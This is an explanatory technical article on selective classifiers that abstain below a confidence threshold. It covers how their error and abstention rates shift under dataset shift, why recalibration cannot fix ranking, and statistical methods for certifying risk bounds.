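# How Selective Classifiers' Error and Abstention Rates Drift When Conditions Change

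## What an abstention threshold does

A selective classifier is a machine-learning classifier that may decline to answer. For every input, it computes a label and a *confidence score*, a number that should be high when the label is likely to be right. If the score reaches a threshold, the classifier outputs the label. Otherwise it abstains, and the input can go to a human expert, a more powerful model or a further round of data collection (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). C. K. Chow worked out the theory in papers of 1957 and 1970. Researchers have since called the idea the reject option, selective prediction and confidence-based abstention, with little difference in meaning.

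Engineers choose the threshold using validation data, which are labelled inputs kept out of training. On these data they can measure how often the classifier errs when it answers and how often it abstains. Both rates depend on the inputs as well as the threshold, so they may change with a new camera, season or city even if the classifier and threshold stay the same.

A classifier might label the vehicle in a small patch of an overhead photograph as a car, van, lorry or bus, and pass doubtful patches to an analyst. A wrong label that clears the threshold is a *silent error*, because it enters the records with nothing to mark it as wrong. A refused patch takes up the analyst's time, which is wasted if the classifier's label was right.

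### Coverage and selective risk

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $f(x)$ for the classifier's label, $s(x)$ for the confidence score and $t$ for the threshold. The classifier answers when $s(x) \ge t$. *Coverage* is the share of images it answers, and the abstention rate is one minus coverage:

$$\phi(t) = P\big(s(x) \ge t\big)$$

*Selective risk* is the error rate among the answered images only:

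$$R(t) = \frac{P\big(f(x) \ne y \ \text{and}\ s(x) \ge t\big)}{\phi(t)}$$

On a validation set, counts replace the probabilities. Selective risk is the share of accepted images that are misclassified, so at 80% coverage and 25% selective risk, silent errors make up 20% of all images.

The most common score is one that a neural network already produces. The last layer usually gives one positive number per class, the numbers add up to one, and the largest of them serves as the score. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls this the softmax response. Whether such numbers should be called probabilities is disputed, but the paper points out that a score only has to put the images in the right order. A score's *ranking* is its ability to place correct predictions above wrong ones, and it can differ a good deal between two scores computed from the same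 network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the softmax response gave about 10% error at 60% coverage. A rival score, which measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off, gave more than 20%.

The ideal score for ranking predictions is the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, where $p_c$ is the distribution of correctly classified images and $p_w$ is the distribution of misclassified ones. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gets this result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma by treating every prediction as a statistical test between two hypotheses, "this label is right" and "this label is wrong". Any score that sorts images in the same order does equally well. Nobody knows the two distributions in practice, but the softmax response matches their order if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 are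 right. Modern networks are often not calibrated.

### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves through the validation images' scores in order. The table shows this calculation for ten invented patches.

| Score | Classifier's label | Correct label | Coverage with the threshold here | Errors among answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
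| 0.99 | car | car | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | lorry | bus | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.95 | car | car | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.93 | bus | bus | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.90 | car | car | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.84 | lorry | lorry | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.76 | car | van | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.68 | van | van | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.57 | van | car | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.45 | lorry | van | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Moving up from the bottom row is equivalent to raising the threshold. Refusing the two least certain patches removes two errors and lowers selective risk from 40% to 25%. Also refusing the patch at 0.68 removes a correct answer and raises the risk to 29%. The risk rises for longer above 0.84. The bus misclassified as a lorry has a score of 0.97, so each further refusal removes a correct answer and leaves that error in place, until the classifier answers only two patches and gets one of them wrong.

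With an ideal score, each refusal would remove the image most likely to be misclassified among those still answered, so the average chance of error over the rest could only fall or stay level. A rise in risk as coverage falls therefore points to a faulty ranking or just a small sample.

Small samples do not explain every case in which a stricter threshold lowers accuracy. Chodavarapu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery*, trained a network to grade satellite patches as light, moderate or heavy smoke, with uncertain patches going to an analyst. Accuracy was 91.1% on all 6,299 test patches and 96.7% on the more certain half, but only 95.1% on the most certain fifth. Those percentages imply about 62 errors among the most certain 1,260 patches and only about four among the next 630. Chodavarapu attributes the decline to heavy-smoke patches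 dominating the most certain group, but this fits poorly with the paper's own averages, in which light-smoke patches have the lowest uncertainty. The figures are weak evidence about real smoke because the labels come from a formula applied to the colours of the same images, but they do show accuracy falling at a stricter threshold that still kept more than a thousand patches.

A single curve also averages over very different kinds of input. Uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with few training examples, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can therefore widen accuracy gaps between groups of people and even lower accuracy for the group that already fares worst. Something similar may happen to a rare vehicle type. In the smoke data, only 182 test patches were of the moderate class; the network recognised 9% of them and gave them by far the highest average uncertainty.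 Most of the improvement from abstaining can come from no longer giving any answers for such a class.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Chow assigned a loss of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a wrong label and $\varepsilon$ to a refusal. If $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's label for image $x$ is wrong, answering has an expected loss of $r(x)$. *Chow's rule* is therefore to answer when $r(x) < \varepsilon$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with a refusal loss of 0.2. The classifier answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8, and its decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

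It is often hard to quantify how bad an error is relative to an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. One alternative is to cap selective risk at a target $\lambda$ and answer as many images as the cap allows. (A validation estimate below the cap does not guarantee that the true risk is below it; a guarantee requires further statistics.) The other is to set a *coverage floor* $\omega$, a minimum share of images that the classifier must answer, and minimize selective risk while meeting it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends fixing the abstention rate when the bottleneck is handling refused inputs, as it would be for an analyst who can inspect 300 patches a day.

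Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, answers when $r(x)$ is below a cut-off $\alpha$, refuses when $r(x)$ is above it, and if necessary chooses at random when the two are equal. The formulations differ in how they set $\alpha$. In Chow's formulation, where each refusal carries a fixed loss $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ equals $\varepsilon$. With a risk cap, $\alpha$ is at least $\lambda$ and usually higher. For example, under a cap of 2%, the classifier answers on some patches with a greater than 2% chance of error, because easier patches pull the average down. With a coverage floor, $\alpha$ is set so that the classifier answers on the required share of images. Chow's cut-off doesn't depend on the mix of images, but the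 other two must be recalculated whenever the mix changes. This is one reason a threshold that met its target last year can miss it now.

In the table of ten patches, a risk cap of 25% gives a threshold of 0.68, even though the slightly stricter 0.76 would break the cap. A coverage floor of 70% also gives 0.68, because answering eight patches instead of the required seven lowers the risk. If an error counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.25, the threshold with the lowest total loss is 0.84, where one error and four refusals add up to 2. Chow's rule, applied to the scores as if they were probabilities, would answer every patch scoring above 0.75, for a total loss of 2.75.

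*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated class probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class and tried this on remote-sensing images from several sensors.

Even with perfect probabilities, each additional refusal prevents fewer errors as the abstention rate rises. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that, on the curve plotting errors (as a share of all inputs) against refusals, the slope at any point equals the cut-off $\alpha$. If the cut-off is 0.2 and lowering it slightly sends another 100 patches to the analyst, about 20 of them would have been errors. At a cut-off of 0.05, about five of 100 additional patches would have been errors, and the analyst would have to check 95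 correct labels to find them.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

A low score may mean that the image fits two classes, or that it resembles nothing in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls refusal in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection. From straight above and at coarse resolution, a long van and a short lorry can produce the same pixels, and more training images will not help the model tell them apart. Ambiguity also arises when the model is too simple to follow the true boundary between classes. Sources of novelty include situations missing from the training set, broken sensors, gradual drift and deliberately deceptive images.

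Ordinary classifiers handle ambiguity far better than novelty. Most of them learn how likely each label is for a given image, but not how likely the image itself is. An image of a combine harvester, which fits none of the four labels, still gets four probabilities that add up to one, and the probability for "lorry" may well be 0.95. Detecting that the image is unfamiliar requires some model of the training images, such as a measure of how many of them lie close to it.

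Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, built the distinction into a system that maps burn scars, floods and landslides from satellite images. The system uses three groups of signals. The first compares a scene's terrain and land cover with those in the pretraining data. The second measures how far the network's representation of the scene lies from 64 typical representations. The third measures how uncertain an ensemble of models is about the map. A small decision tree combines the signals, so a user can see why the system rejected a scene. Combining them gave a lower risk on accepted scenes than using the ensemble's uncertainty alone.

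*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) argues that novelty detection cannot replace selective classification. A perfect novelty detector would still accept every image in which the classifier confuses a familiar van with a familiar lorry, and an imperfect one also rejects ordinary images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

### How conditions can change

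Researchers use the terms for changed conditions inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradict each other. In the sense they recommend, *covariate shift* means that the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between an input and its correct label, stays the same. For example, a hazy summer makes washed-out patches more common in an overhead camera's images but doesn't change the correct label for any particular patch.

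Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs determine the label, as a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In vehicle recognition, the type of vehicle produces the pixels, so on their strict reading haze would count as a change of concept because it alters how each type looks. Work on selective classification uses the term more loosely. Heng and Soh count a move from photographs of cats to paintings of cats as covariate shift, and haze is a covariate shift in the same sense.

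*Label-prior shift* means that the class frequencies $P(y)$ change while the appearance of each class, $P(x \mid y)$, does not. Suppose the camera moves from a street with equal numbers of vans and lorries to a freight depot with nine lorries for every van. A patch that had an 80% chance of showing a van (odds of four to one) now has about a 31% chance (odds of four to nine). The classifier still labels it a van with a score of 0.8 because the pixels are the same.

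Under *conditional shift*, the relation between input and correct label changes, and so does the classifier's chance of being right on a given input. This happens, for example, if a haulage firm repaints old buses and uses them as lorries, or if a bus company adopts the colours that used to mark delivery vans. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this "concept shift" and consider it the hardest of the three types. A real change can involve more than one type. When Chodavarapu added cloud to the smoke patches, accuracy fell to about 44%, while average uncertainty dropped from 0.074 to between 0.03 and 0.05. The network mistook thick cloud for heavy smoke. Cloudy patches had become more common, which looks like covariate shift, but pixels that used to indicate smoke now often indicated something else. A threshold on that uncertainty would probably have let most of the errors through.

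Finally, a vehicle may turn up that belongs to none of the known classes, such as a tractor. Any answer is then an error, and abstaining is the only acceptable output. Liang and colleagues call such images "label-shifted", which invites confusion with label-prior shift; Heng and Soh speak of semantic shift. To cover unknown classes and changed inputs together, Liang and colleagues keep the formulas for coverage and selective risk and take the probabilities over the new distribution:

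$$\phi_{\text{new}}(t) = P_{\text{new}}\big(s(x) \ge t\big), \qquad R_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}\big(f(x) \ne y \ \text{and}\ s(x) \ge t\big)}{\phi_{\text{new}}(t)}$$

*Threshold transfer* means using these formulas' new images with the old $t$, the one that the engineers chose on the validation data.

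## How a fixed threshold's error and abstention rates move when inputs change

Three numbers determine what an unchanged threshold does on new data. One is the classifier's accuracy $a$ over all inputs, whether it answers them or not. The other two are *pass rates*: $h_c$ is the share of correct predictions whose score reaches the threshold, and $h_w$ is the same share for wrong predictions. Correct answers make up a fraction $a h_c$ of all inputs and silent errors a fraction $(1-a)h_w$, so

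$$\phi = a\,h_c + (1-a)\,h_w, \qquad R = \frac{(1-a)\,h_w}{a\,h_c + (1-a)\,h_w}$$

Psychologists use the same pass rates to study how well people judge their own answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call $h_c$ the type 2 hit rate and $h_w$ the type 2 false alarm rate.

Selective risk is easier to follow as odds, meaning wrong answers divided by correct ones:

$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{h_w}{h_c}$$

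Abstention affects the risk only through $h_w/h_c$, the ratio of the pass rate for wrong answers to the pass rate for correct ones. Halving both pass rates halves coverage but leaves the risk unchanged. If the ratio is above 1, the classifier would have a lower error rate if it answered everything. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) derives this condition for a rule that makes a language model give up on questions it seems unlikely to solve, and warns that a large shift can make the rule discard a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

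When accuracy falls but the pass rates $h_c$ and $h_w$ stay the same, coverage falls by the drop in accuracy times $h_c - h_w$. Coverage therefore hardly changes if the score separates right from wrong predictions poorly. Coverage also depends little on $h_w$ when the classifier is accurate, because few predictions are wrong. However, doubling $h_w$ still doubles the odds that an accepted prediction is wrong.

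### One threshold, four changes

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on validation data. Its scores follow a normal distribution $N(2,1)$, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, for correct predictions and $N(0,1)$ for wrong ones, and it answers only when the score is above a threshold of 1. Of every 1,000 inputs, it labels 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and 757 of the correct labels and 16 of the incorrect ones score above the threshold. The classifier therefore answers 773 inputs, with a selective risk of 2.1%.

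The threshold stays at 1 in each of the following cases, and each starts again from the validation conditions.

| Case | Accuracy | Correct predictions that pass | Wrong predictions that pass | Coverage | Selective risk | Silent errors per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 90% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 77.3% | 2.1% | 16 |
| A: accuracy falls | 70% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 48 |
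| B: all scores fall by 1 | 90% | 50.0% | 2.3% | 45.2% | 0.5% | 2 |
| C: accuracy falls, errors score $N(2,1)$ | 70% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 30.0% | 252 |
| D: accuracy falls, errors score $N(1.29,1)$ | 70% | 84.1% | 61.4% | 77.3% | 23.8% | 184 |

In case A the classifier makes three times as many errors, but the new errors get the same low scores as the old ones. The classifier abstains on 168 of the 200 additional errors. Selective risk still more than triples, because the odds of error before abstention rise from 1:9 to 3:7 and nothing offsets this. The change is in effect a label-prior shift, with "correct" and "wrong" as the two classes.

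The picture is also optimistic for harder inputs. Fleming and Lau point out that people generally tell their right answers from their wrong ones less well on hard tasks than on easy ones. At the extreme, someone guessing at random is sometimes right by luck, and introspection can't identify the lucky guesses. A classifier has the same difficulty with blurred vehicles. When blur lowers its accuracy, the two pass rates will probably also move closer together.

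Case B leaves every label unchanged but lowers every score, as might happen if a dimmer image weakened all of a network's outputs. The classifier now refuses 450 correct labels per 1,000 inputs instead of 143. The analyst's queue grows from 227 patches to 548, but anyone who looked only at the risk, which drops to 0.5%, would conclude that the system had improved. Raising every score by 1 would have the opposite effect, giving coverage of 93.0% and a risk of 5.4%.

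In case C, errors score as high as correct predictions. Abstention then removes both at the same rate, so the error rate among answered inputs is the same as the classifier's error rate on all inputs. Coverage rises because errors that once scored low now pass the threshold. The network that mistook thick cloud for heavy smoke was in a similar position, since its average uncertainty was lower on those images than on clear ones.

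Case D is a milder version in which errors score somewhat lower than correct predictions. Lower accuracy reduces the number of answers by as much as overconfident errors increase it, so coverage stays at 77.3% while selective risk rises more than elevenfold. In the odds formula, lower accuracy and the higher pass rate of errors each multiply the odds of error by about 3.9.

Coverage and risk can rise together, fall together or move in opposite directions, and either can change while the other stays the same. If accuracy rose to 97% and the validation scores kept their distributions, coverage would rise to 82.1% and risk would fall to 0.6%. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting the frames given to a model from 18 to 6 lowered coverage from 87.7% to 78.7%, while risk stayed close to 18%.

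At a given accuracy $a$, coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ have only two limits. Correct answers cannot outnumber correct predictions, so $\phi(1-R) \le a$, and silent errors cannot outnumber wrong predictions, so $\phi R \le 1-a$. Every combination of coverage and risk within these limits corresponds to some pair of pass rates. At 70% accuracy and 77.3% coverage, selective risk can be anything from 9.5% to 38.8%.

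### Coverage is visible without labels and risk is not

You can calculate coverage from the scores alone, as the fraction that reach the threshold. Calculating selective risk also requires the correct labels for the answered inputs, and people use selective classifiers partly to avoid having to check those. A steady abstention rate therefore does not show whether the error rate has changed. In case D, even the average score barely changes, from 1.80 to 1.79.

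Given enough data, a full histogram of the scores would reveal case D, because the scores bunch together more than before. A small change to the case would make even the histogram useless. Suppose the inputs and their scores stay as they were in validation, but two in nine of the formerly correct labels, chosen at random, become wrong because owners have started using their vehicles for something else. Accuracy is again 70%, coverage is 77.3% and selective risk is 23.8%. The histogram is the same as in validation, and no analysis of the scores or images could find a difference.

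The analyst labels only the refused patches. In case D, those labels would show the classifier's error rate on refused patches rising from 37% to 51%. This is a useful hint that accepted patches have also become less reliable, but only a hint, because error rates above and below the threshold need not move together. The analyst would never see a group of vehicles that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence.

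Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of the problem in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know exactly how the original inputs and labels were distributed, and how the new inputs are distributed. Without restrictions on the classifier, we can work out its accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the shift allow only one relation between new inputs and new labels. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones, and label-prior shift is another. But the same unlabelled images can be consistent with both. At the freight depot, the patches that used to have an 80% chance of showing a van now have about a 31% chance under label-prior shift, but still 80% under covariate shift.

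Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical estimator called average thresholded confidence. It uses its own cut-off, set so that the share of validation inputs scoring below it equals the validation error rate. The share of new inputs scoring below that cut-off is the estimated error rate over all new inputs. Across several image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

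Applied to the example, the method gives a cut-off of about 0.28 and the following estimates:

| Case | Estimated error rate over all inputs | True error rate over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 4% | 30% |
| D | 8% | 30% |

The estimate moves in the right direction in case A, gives a false alarm in case B, and shows an improvement in the two cases with the most silent errors. The estimator counts low scores as errors, so it works to the extent that low scores still go with errors after a shift. The benchmark results suggest that this holds for many shifts, but an operator without labels cannot tell whether it holds for the current one.

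### A misplaced threshold and a lost ranking

Some of the damage in the four cases is reversible. In case B, the scores still rank correct predictions above wrong ones just as well as before, but the threshold is in the wrong place. An input scoring exactly 1 had a 10% chance of being wrong in validation and now has a 1.5% chance, so the classifier abstains on inputs it should answer. Moving the threshold to 0 restores the original coverage and risk.

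A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots $h_c$ against $h_w$ as the threshold varies, and it does not depend on the threshold chosen. In the example, it is 92% for the validation data and cases A and B, 69% for case D, and 50%, no better than chance, for case C.

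Case C therefore has a selective risk of 30% at every threshold. In case D, raising the threshold lowers the risk, but slowly. At a threshold of 3, the classifier answers 12% of inputs, and 10.5% of those answers are wrong. Bringing the risk back to 2.1% would require a threshold of about 5.7, at which the classifier would answer fewer than one input in 10,000.

Case A lies in between. Its ranking is intact, but there are more errors to filter out. A threshold of 1.95 brings the risk back to 2.1% but lowers coverage to 37%. No threshold can restore both the 2.1% risk and the 77% coverage, because the classifier is right on only 70% of inputs.

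Comparing cases at the same coverage separates the loss of accuracy from the loss of ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure selective classifiers against an ideal that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. With 70% accuracy and 77.3% coverage, even this ideal has a risk of 9.5%. Case A's ranking has a risk of 14% when the threshold is lowered to 0.36 to give the same coverage, and case D has a risk of 23.8%. The difference of almost ten percentage points between A and D comes from ranking alone, and adjusting the threshold cannot remove it without reducing coverage.

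A classifier can also be more confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gave wrong predictions a negative confidence. They proved that if the resulting distribution is normal, or belongs to a wider family of symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold always raises selective accuracy when overall accuracy is above 50% and always lowers it when overall accuracy is below 50%. In their experiment with celebrity photographs, a hair-colour classifier was wrong more than half the time on one combination of hair colour and gender. As the threshold rose, its accuracy on that group fell further, while its accuracy over all the photographs improved. If such a group became more common, the pooled accuracy would fall and the share of errors that pass the threshold might rise,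 even though no individual photograph's score had changed.

Pooling inputs can also make a misplaced threshold look like a worse ranking. Suppose half the inputs come from the original camera and half from a dim camera whose scores are all lower by 1, as in case B. The ranking measure is still 92% within each camera, but it is 90% over the pooled inputs because some correct predictions from the dim camera now score below errors from the original one. A separate threshold for each camera can fix this, but a single threshold cannot.

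Standard evaluations often measure only one of the two problems. *SIEVES* (2026) notes that the area under the risk-coverage curve measures how well a score ranks answers, not whether a particular threshold still works after a shift. Case B would look perfect by this measure.

Real scores seldom follow the tidy distributions of the example, so the diagnosis can be uncertain. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured how three small language models scored their own correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Scores varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and setting. Cacioli fitted normal distributions with unequal spreads and concluded that one model, Mistral, separated right from wrong answers better than another, Llama-3-Instruct, and needed only a different threshold. However, the area under the ROC curve, which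 requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, is higher for Llama-3-Instruct (0.77) than for Mistral (0.71). Cacioli also advises caution about the fitted values for Mistral, so the case for changing only its threshold is weak.

### Why recalibration cannot restore the ranking

Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the probability that the label is right. Most simple methods are monotone, meaning that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. If the new scores keep the old order without creating ties, the 773 highest-scoring inputs out of 1,000 stay the same, and so do the errors among them. This is true for any number of top-scoring inputs, so the whole risk-coverage curve stays the same.

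*Temperature scaling* is the most widely used method. It divides a network's raw outputs, called logits, by a constant $T$ before the last layer turns them into probabilities. Suppose that the score $s$ in the example comes from a second model that answers a two-class question: is this label right or wrong? If $s$ is the logit for "right" minus the logit for "wrong", the scaled probability is

$$p_T(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}$$

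For any positive $T$, the recalibrated probability rises with $s$, so recalibration doesn't change how the inputs are ranked. It can still change which inputs the system accepts if the engineers keep the old cut-off on the probability. At $T=1$, the score threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73. At $T=2$, an input needs a score of 2 to reach that probability, so temperature scaling has the same effect as raising the score threshold from 1 to 2. On the validation data, this gives 45.2% coverage and 0.5% risk, as in case B.

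In case C, the best possible recalibration would assign every input a probability of 0.7. This would be perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the classifier's labels are right, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which labels to trust. However, an operator who required 90% confidence would get no answers, instead of answers with a 30% error rate. Finding the 0.7 figure requires true labels for inputs from the new conditions.

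With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by their highest probability, because that probability depends on all the logits. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, two inputs have logits $(-2,-3,-3)$ and $(0,-0.1,-3)$. Their highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at $T=1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T=3$, so the second input then ranks higher. Liang and colleagues found that multiplying a four-class classifier's logits by different constants changed its risk-coverage curve without changing any predicted labels. They recommend using the difference between the two largest logits as the score, since rescaling doesn't change how it ranks inputs.

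It is less clear how much this reordering matters. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are very rare because the scores of two inputs cross only at isolated temperatures. But in their own example, the inputs stay swapped at every temperature above the crossing point, which weakens the argument. Their measurements are better evidence. On a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling made the probabilities of three networks more accurate but left the gap to the ideal ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most. Unlike a monotone rescaling, averaging adds new information about each input, because the networks' predictions may differ on an image that any one of them would have labelled with confidence.

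## Thresholds with guarantees when conditions stay the same

A selective classifier can exceed its risk cap even if nothing about its inputs changes, because the risk measured on the validation data may by chance be lower than the true risk. Several methods account for this by producing a *certificate*, a statement that selective risk at the chosen threshold is at most the target $\lambda$. Each method issues a false certificate with probability at most $\delta$. Papers on these methods call the validation data *calibration data*, whether or not the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities.

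### Why a threshold that just meets the target overshoots it

The obvious procedure, lowering the threshold while the measured selective risk stays within the target, can select a threshold whose true risk is above the target. Suppose the target is 5% and a threshold has a true risk of 7%. If 100 calibration inputs are accepted, there is a 29% chance that five or fewer of them are misclassified and the threshold appears to meet the target. The procedure also checks many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, so it favours thresholds at which errors happened to be scarce.

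Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give a rough argument for how often this goes wrong. If risk rises smoothly as the threshold falls, the search stops close to the point where the true risk equals the target, so the true risk should exceed the target about half the time. They tested this on models that choose between options written as text. They treated 2,000 labelled requests to a voice assistant as the whole population and drew thousands of calibration sets of 1,000 requests each. The true risk exceeded the target in 39% to 53% of the draws when the target was strict enough to matter.

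Results can be worse with small calibration sets. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) used 200 simulated calibration inputs, and the procedure exceeded its 5% target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were before abstention. They point out that this contradicts no theorem, because the procedure never came with a guarantee.

### An exact bound for one threshold

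Suppose the engineers fix a threshold before they see any calibration labels. The classifier then answers $n$ of the calibration inputs and gets $k$ of them wrong. If the inputs are independent, each answer has the same probability of being wrong, namely the true selective risk $R$, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. If the risk were $p$, the probability of $k$ or fewer errors would be

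$$F(k;n,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

For $k<n$, this probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. It therefore equals $\delta$ at exactly one value of $p$, called the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* $U$ after a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. Any risk above $U$ would produce $k$ or fewer errors with probability less than $\delta$.

The bound is too low when $U<R$. Because $F$ falls as $p$ rises, this is the same as $F(k;n,R)<\delta$, which means the error count is in the extreme lower tail of its distribution. By definition, this happens with probability at most $\delta$ for any $R$.

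To certify a target, one doesn't need to compute $U$. As Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, prove from the same falling curve, $U\le\lambda$ exactly when $F(k;n,\lambda)\le\delta$. With no errors, the condition is

$$(1-\lambda)^n\le\delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

For a 5% target and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 accepted inputs without an error are enough. With one error, the condition is

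$$0.95^n+n\,(0.05)\,0.95^{\,n-1}\le0.05$$

The left side is 0.0521 at $n=92$ and just under 0.05 at $n=93$. Certifying 5% therefore requires 93 accepted inputs if there is one error, 124 if there are two and 153 if there are three. Even with three errors, the observed error rate can be no higher than about 2%. In the worked example of the previous section, 16 errors among 773 answers gave a measured risk of 2.1%, and the upper bound is about 3.1%.

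Simpler formulas need more data. Hoeffding's inequality, which also applies to losses other than right or wrong, needs 600 error-free answers, while the exact bound needs 59. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, with a 10% target, the exact bound certified thresholds with an average coverage of 54.5%, while Hoeffding's inequality never certified one.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The exact bound applies to one threshold chosen in advance. If engineers test 100 thresholds at a 5% failure probability each, the chance of at least one false certificate may be far above 5%. The standard remedy is to test each threshold at $\delta/100$, which is called the *Bonferroni correction*. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). For a target error rate of 5%, the correction raises the minimum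 number of error-free answers needed from 59 to 149.

Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a cheaper search, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), which tests only about $\log_2 m$ thresholds for $m$ calibration inputs:

1. Sort the calibration inputs by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold to the score of the middle input.
3. Count the errors among the accepted inputs and compute the exact bound, using $\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ instead of $\delta$.
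4. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards the lowest score still under consideration. Otherwise, move halfway towards the highest.
5. After $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

The last threshold in step 5 may have failed its test, in which case its bound is above the target. A user has to check the bound or keep the last threshold that passed.

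The paper's first test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network with 93.5% accuracy. It used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to evaluate it. The search takes 13 rounds with 5,000 images. The stated failure probability was 0.1%.

| Target risk | Risk on calibration images | Bound | Risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
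| 1% | 0.79% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.60% | 2.98% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.62% | 3.99% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.26% | 6.00% | 5.72% | 97.8% |

The test risk is below the bound in every row, but the bounds are tighter than the paper's formula allows. In the first row, the classifier accepted about 3,911 calibration images and got about 31 wrong. With a failure probability of 0.001 split over 13 rounds, the exact bound for those counts is about 1.5%. The reported bound of 0.99% corresponds to a failure probability of about 12% for that one threshold, and the other rows have the same problem. The table is still good evidence that abstention greatly reduces this network's error rate, but it is poor evidence that the method certified a 1% risk with 99.9% confidence.

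### A gap in the proof

The proof of SGR's guarantee treats the accepted inputs in each round as an independent sample from everything the classifier would accept at that threshold. It applies the exact bound to each round and adds up the failure probabilities.

From the second round on, however, the threshold depends on the labels. The search moves to a lower threshold only if the first round had few errors, and the second round counts those same inputs again. Given that the search reached that threshold, the error count no longer follows the binomial distribution that the bound requires. Without further assumptions, the union bound has to include every threshold the search could visit, roughly $m$ in total. For 5,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target at 95% confidence, that raises the minimum number of error-free answers from 109 to 225.

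The smaller correction can be justified if the engineers fix the candidate thresholds in advance and true risk never rises as the threshold increases. A search whose tests were all correct would follow a path of at most $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ thresholds, and the calibration data would not affect which ones. A real search can leave this path by rejecting a safe threshold, but it then visits only higher thresholds, which are also safe. So if it keeps the last threshold that passed, it can return an unsafe one only if it wrongly certified a threshold on that path. SGR's theorem assumes neither condition, and real selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises.

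A smaller difficulty is that SGR takes its thresholds from the calibration scores themselves. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows how to handle this for a fixed list of ranks, such as the 50th and 100th highest scores. If one counts only the inputs that score strictly above the threshold, those inputs are an independent sample given the threshold's value. One still has to divide the failure probability by the number of ranks.

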